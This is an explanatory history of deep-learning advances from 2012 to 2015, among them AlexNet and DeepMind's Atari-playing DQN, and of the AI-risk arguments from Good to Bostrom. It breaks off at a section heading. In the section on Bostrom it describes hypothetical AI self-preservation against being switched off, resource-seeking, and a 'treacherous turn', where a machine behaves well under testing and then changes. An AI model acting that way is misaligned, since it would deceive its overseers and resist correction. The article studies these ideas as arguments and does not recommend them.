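# Deep-learning results of 2012 to 2015 and the rise of concern about AI risk before AlphaGo

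## What did people fear from AI, and what could neural networks do, before 2012?

Between 2012 and 2015, neural networks, programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, got much better at recognising images, playing Atari video games, transcribing speech and translating text. In the same years, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and a few wealthy funders began to warn in public about AI risk and to pay for work on it. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, above all by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The period ends in January 2016, when the London company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player of the board game Go.

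The deep-learning results and the rise of concern about AI risk came in the same years, so the results may have caused the concern. Whether they did depends on what the people involved knew and said, and when. It also depends on what they already believed, since the case for AI risk is nearly fifty years older than the results.

### The argument from Good to Yudkowsky

Accounts of AI risk usually start with Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent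 machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The later literature centres on that proviso, but Good gave it only half a sentence. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good acknowledged that the human race might become redundant and that the machine's value might be negative, but the tone is mostly enthusiastic. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, which another writer had put at no less than 100,000 million pounds to the world. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that popularised "singularity"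 as a name for what follows such a machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, turned the proviso into a research programme. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its donors included the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues started from Good's intelligence explosion and said the institute aimed to reduce the risk that one would cause a catastrophe.

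Even people who took the idea seriously disagreed about how sudden it would be. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a blog in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to improve through many small advances spread over many competing organisations, as most technologies have. Yudkowsky thought that one program able to improve its own design might leave everybody else behind in a short time, which they called "foom". Good's argument reached academic philosophy in 2010, when Chalmers restated it and examined it step by step in *The Singularity*. The subject had also come up in computer science, where Russell had put a few pages on the consequences of success in AI into a 1994 textbook.

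### Bostrom's version, premise by premise

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought these strands together in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that most of the later public discussion refers to. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book came out in the middle of the deep-learning years, but its central premises were older. Bostrom had published the two premises about goals in a 2012 article, and the researcher Stephen Omohundro had argued for much of the second in 2008.

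The argument depends on superintelligence being possible. Bostrom points to the brain, a working general intelligence that engineers could use as a template. He thinks the brain's existence strongly supports the claim that machine intelligence is feasible, but doesn't indicate when it will arrive.

The next premise, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine which ends an agent pursues. A machine could be superb at it and aim only to increase the number of paperclips in existence. One objection is that a mind clever enough to grasp moral truths would be moved by them. Bostrom can answer that an agent might understand that an act is wrong and do it anyway. But the thesis only concerns what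 is possible, so it leaves open which goals a machine would end up with when engineers actually build one.

The next claim is that most goals give a machine reasons to seek resources. Whatever its final goal, a machine will usually achieve it better by staying in operation, keeping that goal, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more matter and energy. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The paperclip machine does not hate people, but it has reason to harm them because they are made of atoms it could use and might switch it off.

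Bostrom argues that even a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, would not limit the resources a machine could use. A machine that reasons in probabilities never becomes completely certain that it has made a million, so it always has some use for extra resources to count them again. This argument works against a machine that maximizes its probability of success. It is weaker against one that stops at "good enough", so Bostrom argues instead that nothing prevents such a machine from choosing an extreme plan to meet a modest target.

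The last main premise is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. Whether it could depends on speed, and Bostrom offers a simple equation for speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power, the top of the fraction, is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system. Recalcitrance, the bottom, is how strongly the system resists being improved. While people do the designing, optimisation power grows slowly. Once the machine does most of it, optimisation power grows with the machine's own intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel and growth is steady. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on how recalcitrance behaves near human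 level, which nobody had measured and which Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about. A project ends up with no rivals if it goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, but with many if it takes thirty years.

Together, these claims suggest that the first superintelligence may be powerful, indifferent to human welfare and in competition with people for resources. Bostrom adds that testing it beforehand might not help, because a machine with bad goals has reason to behave well while it is still weak. He calls its later change in behavior the "treacherous turn". He phrases the conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome as a question in a chapter title, and he concedes in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong".

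### How much Bostrom wrote about deep learning

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers, so that they learn their own features from raw data. It was the main news in AI by the time Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. The book's opening chapter surveys the field's past and present and covers neural networks and the standard method of training them, but it never mentions deep learning, and the index has no entry for it. The bibliography includes a famous 1986 paper on neural networks, but not the paper on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs, or DeepMind's paper on its Atari program. Timing is enough to explain the Atari omission, since Bostrom was still checking web references in late October 2013 and DeepMind first described the program that December, but the ImageNet result had already been public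 for a year.

Bostrom mostly described an older kind of AI as the state of the art. He judged speech recognition accurate enough for practical use and credited this to hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that deep learning was then displacing. He considered machine translation imperfect but usable, and wrote that recognising objects and analysing visual scenes had "proved challenging". His table of game-playing programs includes checkers, chess and IBM's quiz-show winner Watson. It rates Go programs at the level of a very strong amateur, on course to beat the world champion in about a decade. His chapter on possible routes to superintelligence has seven pages on AI, six on scanning and simulating a human brain, and eight on improving human biology.

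In the expert surveys Bostrom reports, the median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. He thought these figures gave too little probability to a late arrival, and he states in the preface that it is "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough is near.

None of the premises depends on a particular way of building AI. A program that labels photographs well gives people who accept the premises a reason to expect superintelligence sooner, but it gives people who reject orthogonality hardly any reason to change their minds.

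### What AI researchers thought in 2009

The best single record of established opinion comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, but not Russell. Ng would soon become prominent in deep learning.

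Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on these questions suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The two chairs also contrasted AI with biology in 1975, when researchers faced a rush of new techniques and a recent moratorium on experiments. AI had instead made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own practitioners called somewhat disappointing.

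The panel's members agreed that more research would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems. Some also wanted a more precise definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work on its likelihood could begin. The panel spent at least as much effort on nearer-term problems: malicious software that learns about its victims, legal liability when an autonomous system does damage, and machines that display feelings they do not have.

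This is a useful but rough baseline, since it is an interim summary by the two chairs and doesn't report how many people held each view. Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not set out that rationale. The closest the summary comes to a reason is the field's slow pace, which might no longer hold if progress sped up.

### How a neural network learns

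Good had assumed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain an artificial neural net, and that a teacher would instruct it rather like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement. The neural networks of 2010 were more modest but worked on a fairly similar principle.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, and passes the resulting number to the next layer. The connection strengths are called weights or parameters. The program starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce its error on a set of examples.

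The simplest case has one weight, w, and no curve. Suppose a program predicts monthly rent, in thousands of dollars, by multiplying the number of rooms by w. The starting weight is 0.5. The first example is a flat with two rooms that rents for 3. The program predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low, and squaring that difference gives an error of 4.

To decide which way to move the weight, the program computes the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w changes. For a squared error this is 2 × (prediction − target) × input, here 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. The program then takes a small step in that direction:

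new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The prediction rises to 1.8 and the error falls from 4 to 1.44. A second step brings the weight to 1.14 and the error to about 0.52. Further steps move the weight closer to 1.5, where the prediction is exactly right. This method is called gradient descent, and training a large network uses it to adjust millions of weights at once, over a great many examples.

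In a network with several layers, an early weight affects the error only through the layers after it. The backpropagation algorithm, which the 1986 paper in Bostrom's bibliography made famous, therefore works backwards from the output, multiplying rates of change layer by layer until it has a gradient for every weight.

Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answer, as the rents do. In reinforcement learning, the program isn't told the right answer but learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, such as points in a game. This is hard because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. An early success was TD-Gammon, a neural network that reached championship level at backgammon in 1992, largely by playing against itself.

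Researchers compare programs using benchmarks, which combine a fixed task, a fixed scoring rule and test examples held back from training so that a program cannot succeed by memorising. In the ImageNet challenge, which began in 2010, programs must choose the correct label for an image from 1,000 categories. The usual score is top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. For example, a program that labels a photograph of a leopard as jaguar, cheetah, snow leopard, leopard and tabby cat is counted as correct. Benchmarks make progress easy to see and quote, but a score measures performance only on that task.

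### Why most researchers had set neural networks aside

By the 1990s neural networks could read handwritten digits on cheques, and Bostrom mentions one that could distinguish the sonar signatures of submarines, mines and sea life better than human experts could. For ordinary photographs, the best systems of 2010 instead used features that people had designed by hand, such as descriptions of the edges in each patch of an image, and fed them to a separate, simpler learning program.

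Deep networks were hard to train partly because each unit usually computed its output with an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeded a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, so over ten layers they alone can shrink the training signal about a millionfold, and the early layers barely learn. Rival methods, above all the support vector machine, didn't have this problem. Their training leads to a single best solution, their theory was tidier, and they did as well as neural networks or better on the small data sets of the time.

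The other part was scale. Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, dated the core ideas to the mid-1980s in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides he prepared about five years after the panel met. He said the ideas had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He also noted that nobody in the field had predicted the advance and that many researchers "had moved away from neural nets".

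Neural networks had been set aside but not abandoned. Bostrom counted more than 150,000 academic papers on them since their revival and still called them an important approach. But he listed them with decision trees, support vector machines and several other classification methods, each with its own strengths, and said he did not want to "sing the praises" of one over the rest. That was an orthodox view when he was writing in 2013, but a few research groups had already shown it to be out of date.

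### Naming a result, seeing it and being moved by it

The claim that deep learning made people afraid of AI is a claim about their reasons, which are unevenly documented. Someone may name a result in a speech because it was in the news that week, long after making up their mind. Someone else may be badly shaken by a private demonstration and never mention it in public. Naming a result, having been shown it and having been moved by it therefore each need separate evidence.

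Naming is the easiest of these to check. A cited result is a specific system or experiment that someone named in a dated source when arguing that AI is risky. Someone makes a general-progress claim by stating that AI is advancing fast without naming a particular result. Bostrom makes one when he writes that "the last few years have seen a resurgence of interest in AI", and his evidence is that some 160,000 people signed up for an online course at Stanford. TD-Gammon is not a cited result either, because Bostrom names it in his book as part of a survey of what game programs can do, not as grounds for alarm.

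Evidence of contact is weaker still. In the book's acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Musk, Russell and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis for extensive discussions. All three were therefore in touch with Bostrom before the book came out, but the acknowledgements don't show what Hassabis may have told anyone about DeepMind's programs.

The date of a source matters as much as its wording. Selman remembered the mood of the 2009 panel as one of "no high urgency", and the interim report from that year supports him. He also wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were at last starting to "see" and "hear". His account is informed, since he was there, but it is a retrospective judgement about colleagues in general, and no document from the time of the change supports it. Once a technology has succeeded, people who worried early can easily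 come to remember it as the thing that worried them, which could affect an interview given in 2020 but not a letter written in 2013.

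## What did AlexNet do in 2012, and why did it change the field?

AlexNet is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Its top-5 error was about 16 per cent, against 26 per cent for the next-best team. Almost every part of the design already existed, and much of its success came from the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

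### ImageNet and its contest

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who began building ImageNet after moving to Princeton in January 2007. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) traces the idea partly to Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the next office who had helped create WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. Li took about 22,000 of its nouns for things that can be photographed and set out to collect hundreds of photographs of each. Her previous collection had about 9,000 images in 101 categories.

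Search engines supplied the candidate pictures, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that checking them with help from undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut this to two years, with three people looking at each of 14 million images. Many colleagues doubted that the learning programs of the time could use so much data. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a 2024 history by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, a mentor told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far". When the collection was ready in 2009, the field's main conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li started the contest partly to get people to use the collection.

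The organisers describe the rules in Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Each team receives about 1.2 million labelled photographs. None of the 1,000 categories contains another, but some are very similar, such as the 90 breeds of dog on the 2012 list. The teams then run their programs on new photographs and send their guesses to a server for scoring. Since 2011 the organisers have kept the correct answers for these photographs secret. A program is allowed five guesses per photograph because each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows several objects, and the program might name one of the others first.

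Programs that combined hand-designed features with a support vector machine won the first two contests. Their error rates were 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. Li began to wonder whether the contest was too hard to be useful.

### One photograph through the network

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reprints the 2012 paper with a new prologue and epilogue. One of its test photographs shows a leopard. The program first shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long, crops it to a square, and takes a patch of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, with no built-in description of what an edge, a spot or a leg looks like.

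AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same small learned filters at every position in the image. A filter is a little grid of weights. The network lays it over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the results, and then moves the filter along and does the same again. Take a tiny black-and-white image of a bright vertical stripe, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark, and a 3×3 filter:

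```
image              filter
0 0 1 1 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0        -1  0  1
0 0 1 1 0 0
```

With the filter in the top left corner, each of its three rows gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, for a total of 3. Over the right side of the stripe the same sum comes to −3. The filter fits in four positions across and two down, which gives:

```
3  3 -3 -3
3  3 -3 -3
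```

This filter responds strongly wherever an image changes from dark to bright, left to right. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours, and moves them across the image four pixels at a time. The layer outputs 290,400 numbers. If each had its own weight for every input number, the layer would need about 44 billion weights. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs only about 35,000. This reduction depends on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one corner of a photograph is worth detecting in the others too.

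A person chose the weights in the example above, but the weights in AlexNet's filters start out random and gradient descent adjusts them. After training, many first-layer filters respond to edges and stripes at particular angles, and others to blobs of colour. Vision researchers had spent years designing edge detectors by hand, whereas AlexNet learned its own from labelled photographs.

Next comes the nonlinear function, which in AlexNet is the rectified linear unit:

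f(x) = max(0, x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the rows of the example become 3, 3, 0, 0. Its slope is exactly 1 for any positive input, so the training signal shrinks much less than it does with S-shaped curves in deep networks. On a smaller set of images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times faster than one with an older S-shaped curve. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) labeled the old curve "Very bad (slow to train)" in the slides they showed at the contest's workshop.

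Pooling then shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each neighbourhood. With two-by-two neighbourhoods, the example becomes two numbers, 3 and 0. They still show a dark-to-bright edge on the left, but no longer exactly where it is. A leopard's spot can therefore shift by a pixel or two without changing much in the later layers. AlexNet pools after three of its five convolutional layers, using neighbourhoods that overlap slightly.

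Each later convolutional layer applies its filters to the previous layer's outputs, so the second layer can respond to combinations of edges, the third to combinations of those, and so on. After pooling, the fifth layer's output is 9,216 numbers, which go into a fully connected layer of 4,096 units. Each unit has a separate weight for every input, so this layer has 9,216 × 4,096, or nearly 38 million, weights, well over half of the network's 60 million. A second layer of 4,096 units follows, and then a final layer of 1,000, one for each category. The whole network has about 650,000 units.

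The last layer produces a score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories

Suppose there were only three categories, and the scores were 5 for leopard, 3 for jaguar and 1 for snow leopard. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 86.7 per cent for leopard, 11.7 for jaguar and 1.6 for snow leopard. Training adjusts all the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. On the real leopard photograph, AlexNet gave much probability only to kinds of cat.

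Krizhevsky and colleagues also looked for photographs that produced similar numbers in the network's last layer before the scores. Starting from a picture of an elephant, they found other elephants in quite different poses, in pictures whose pixels had little in common with those of the first. The network had therefore learned something more general than how to match one image against another.

### Training 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs

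A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels of 1.2 million photographs carry about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million weights. A network with so many weights can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting.

One remedy was data augmentation, making extra training examples by altering the existing ones. The program cut a random patch of 224 by 224 pixels out of each 256 by 256 image and sometimes mirrored it. This multiplied the number of possible examples by 2,048, although many were nearly identical. The program also varied the colours slightly, since a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is. During testing the network averaged its predictions over ten patches of each photograph, which reduced top-5 error on the 2010 test photographs from 18.3 to 17.0 per cent.

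The other remedy was dropout, which Hinton's group had only recently introduced. For each training example, the program randomly switched off about half the units in the first two fully connected layers. No unit could then depend on particular other units being active, so each had to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. During testing, all the units were on, and their outputs were halved to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

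Training went through the whole collection about 90 times and adjusted the weights after every 128 photographs, about 840,000 times in all. Krizhevsky ran it on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were made for video games and priced at about $500 each at launch. A graphics card does many small calculations at once, which makes it well suited to multiplying inputs by weights. The network was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so Krizhevsky put half of it on each and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. One training run took five or six days. According to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, and he spent about a year adjusting the design and retraining.

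The network's accuracy depended on its size. A version with half as many filters in each convolutional layer, small enough for one graphics chip (GPU), had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher. Removing any single middle layer also made the results worse. Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". If so, image recognition would get better even without new ideas, because the games industry was already paying for faster chips.

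### Why the winning error is both 15.3 and 16.4 per cent

A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered the error to 16.4 per cent. The team then trained two more networks, each with an extra layer, on the whole ImageNet collection as of autumn 2011, about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories. They trained these two further on the contest's photographs. Averaging the predictions of all seven networks lowered the error to 15.3 per cent.

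The paper's summary gives the lower figure as the winning result, and many later accounts repeat it. Russakovsky and colleagues use 16.4 per cent to compare years because they count only entries trained on the data that every team received, so 16.4 is the better number for judging the method. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. In their 2017 prologue the winners wrote that their network "almost halved" the error rate, which slightly overstates the reduction of 42 per cent with the extra data and 37 per cent without it.

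Chance can't explain the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the organisers put AlexNet's error between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent and the runner-up's between 25.7 and 26.7. The Toronto team also won the contest's other main task, which required programs to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Its error was 34.2 per cent, against 50.0 for the second-placed team, from Oxford.

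### Was AlexNet a break in the trend?

The table gives the winning entry in each of the first five contests, counting only entries that used the supplied data.

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error | Reduction from previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional networks | 16.4% | 36% |
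| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | Google | Convolutional networks | 6.7% | 43% |

The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, the only earlier improvement available for comparison. In 2012 it fell by 9.4 points, nearly four times as much. If it had fallen by 3 points, still more than the year before, the 2012 winner would have had an error of about 23 per cent.

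AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, compared AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement with the usual 2.4 points a year. The improvement was almost four years' worth of progress, so AlexNet came about three years early. But cutting the error rate from 50 per cent to 49 is much easier than cutting it from 2 to 1. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation in two other ways. The result is four years using the logarithm of the error, which treats equal percentage reductions as equal progress, and six years using 1 divided by the error. None of the three results reaches ten years, the size of jump the study was testing for. The study is part of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which applies the same kind of test to technologies far from AI, including the size of ships.

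I̶t is hard to put much weight on the exact number of years.

AI Impacts acknowledges that a trend drawn from a single interval could easily be wrong. The contest also changed, as the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so either the new categories were harder or the older methods had stopped improving. If the older methods had stopped improving, the earlier trend was almost flat, and AlexNet was far more than six years ahead of it.

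A fairer comparison uses the 2010 test photographs, for which the organisers later released the correct labels. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2 per cent on them, and the best published result with hand-designed features was 25.7 per cent. A single AlexNet network had an error of 17.0 per cent. This was a real jump over earlier methods, though nobody can say with confidence how many years of ordinary progress it represented.

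The error rate fell by a larger percentage in 2014 than it had with AlexNet in 2012, so 2012 looks more like the start of a steeper trend than a single jump.

AlexNet's win is weak evidence for either side of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. Three people with two graphics cards beat every established vision group by almost ten percentage points, which may seem to favour Yudkowsky. But the team published its method and code, and in 2013 nine teams achieved error rates below 16.4 per cent. The lead had lasted about a year, much as Hanson would have expected. Yudkowsky's argument, though, concerned a program that improves its own design, which AlexNet could not do.

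### Why the result surprised people

The method surprised people at least as much as the score. Lee took a computer science course at Princeton in 2008, in the building where Li's team was working, and came away thinking neural networks were a backwater. Li held much the same view when she saw the 2012 results. In her memoir, quoted by Understanding AI, she wrote that most of her colleagues regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

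Many vision researchers thought they had to build a detailed human understanding of the task into any program for recognising objects. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks in the late 1980s, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Many also still thought deep networks were too hard to train.

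That belief came from experience with much smaller networks. A document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had a broadly similar design, with eight layers and a thousand times as many weights. In the 1990s LeCun lacked the chips and labelled photographs to train anything so large, so the sceptics had seen only small networks. They judged those correctly but were wrong to expect the same of bigger ones.

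In 2011, the year before AlexNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, also trained on graphics cards, won four image-recognition contests. Hsu explains that these contests used smaller collections of images and did not change the field. Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley and one of the sceptics, had told Hinton that to persuade Malik's colleagues, he would need results on the real-world data they used themselves, and ImageNet met that condition.

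Krizhevsky presented the work to a standing-room crowd in Florence in October 2012. Afterwards, LeCun called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". According to Hsu, the field's veterans weren't convinced. But opinion changed quickly. The contest's records show that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years together, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. In 2014 there were 36 teams, and almost all of them did. In a commentary accompanying the reprint, *What Led Computer Vision to Deep Learning?* (2017), Malik called the AlexNet paper the one "most responsible for this third wave" of interest in neural networks.

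In 2012 the winners were cautious about what they had achieved. They reported a record on a difficult set of images and added that their network was still many orders of magnitude short of the part of the human brain that recognises objects. AlexNet also had no goals and took no actions, so anyone who found it alarming in 2012 had to be thinking about what the same method might do next. In their 2017 prologue, the winners made a broader claim. They wrote that, with enough data and computation, "learning beats programming for complicated tasks" that involve many noisy cues. This applies to far more than photographs, and it would matter to anyone wondering how far AI might go.

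### What the companies did

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company, DNNresearch, hoping that a large technology firm would buy it to hire them. Google bought it in early 2013 for $44 million. Hinton worked at Google for the next decade while keeping his post in Toronto. Sutskever stayed for a few years and then co-founded OpenAI.

Other companies recruited from the same small group of specialists. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013 under Kai Yu, who had been on the team that won the first ImageNet challenge with hand-designed features. In 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, to lead its research, including a new laboratory in Silicon Valley. Facebook announced an AI laboratory in December 2013 and put LeCun in charge.

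The lists of contest entrants show some of this movement. Company researchers had competed from the beginning, including those from NEC and Xerox who won the first two contests. Start-ups and internet companies later joined them. Clarifai, which won in 2013, was the start-up of Matthew Zeiler, who also entered that year with a colleague from New York University. Google's winning team in 2014 included Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet, who had competed for Berkeley and New York University the year before.

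Speech recognition was another reason for the hiring. Hinton's students had their first successes with graphics cards in that field, and Google and Microsoft were already selling speech recognition or building it into their products. But AlexNet's success with photographs was harder to dismiss, because so many experts had said that neural networks would never be able to recognize images, and the contest had measured the result in public.

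## How did DeepMind's DQN learn to play Atari games, and how well did it play?

DQN (deep Q-network), which DeepMind built the year after AlexNet, chose actions, whereas AlexNet could only label photographs. DQN learned by trial and error to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. Its input was the picture on the screen, and its only measure of success was the score.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* in December 2013, which tested the program on seven games. Google bought DeepMind early the next year for a reported $400 million. A longer paper on the program, published in *Nature* in February 2015, covered 49 games.

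Bostrom's argument is about machines that pursue goals. DQN was a small working example of such a machine, and the same learning method worked on dozens of different games. Both features made it more relevant to AI risk than a better image classifier would have been. But popular accounts often overstated how well it played and how fast it learned.

### Putting a value on every move

DQN is based on Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The method describes a game using states, actions and rewards. The state, s, is the current situation, which for DQN means the last few pictures on the screen. An action, a, is one of the 4 to 18 joystick moves that the game allows. The reward, r, is the change in score that follows.

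The best move is often one that pays off later, so the program adds up future rewards, giving less weight to distant ones:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount, γ (gamma), was 0.99 per move. DQN made about 15 moves per second of game time, so a point scored seven seconds later counted for about 0.35 of a point scored immediately. A point half a minute away counted for about 0.01, so it had very little influence on the program's choice of move.

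The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return that the program can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. A player who knew every Q-value could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest one. Nobody knows them in advance, but the Bellman equation connects each Q-value to those of the next state, s′:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)]

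In other words, a move is worth the points it earns immediately plus 0.99 times the value of the best move available next. Q-learning starts with arbitrary Q-values and repeatedly adjusts each one towards the right-hand side of this equation.

Take Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle left and right to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the program's Q-value for moving left is 2.0. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. On the next screen, the Q-values are 1.2 for left, 0.7 for right and 2.0 for staying still. The highest is 2.0, so the program calculates:

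target = 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98

The old value was 0.98 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the program corrects a tenth of the difference:

new Q-value = 2.0 + 0.1 × (2.98 − 2.0) = 2.098

The move before this one earned no reward, but its value also rises, because its target goes from 0.99 × 2.0 = 1.98 to 0.99 × 2.098, or about 2.08. Q-learning handles rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them by passing credit back in this way, one move at a time. When a move ends the game, there is no next screen, so the target is just the reward.

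### A network in place of a table

Watkins's method kept the Q-values in a table, with an entry for every action in every state. A table works for noughts and crosses, but an Atari game has too many possible screens, and a program would rarely encounter exactly the same one twice. DeepMind replaced the table with a convolutional network that estimates Q-values from the screen image.

The program converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels. It stacked the last four frames because a single frame of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving. This gave the network 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers as input. The 2013 version had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 256 units. The 2015 version had three convolutional layers and 512 units, with about 1.7 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Neither version used pooling, which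 discards some information about position, and the ball's exact position matters a lot in Breakout.

The last layer has one output for each possible action, so the network estimates the value of every move in a single pass. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the estimate:

error = (r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

In the example above, the error is 0.98², or about 0.96. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the output for "left" closer to 2.98. This also changes the estimates for similar screens, so the program can make sensible moves on new screens. Researchers call this approach end-to-end because, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, it uses no hand-designed features between the pixels and the joystick.

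Unlike AlexNet, DQN had no correct labels to learn from. The target of 2.98 consists of one real point and 1.98 points that the network predicted, so early in training the network learns mostly from its own inaccurate predictions.

### Keeping the training stable

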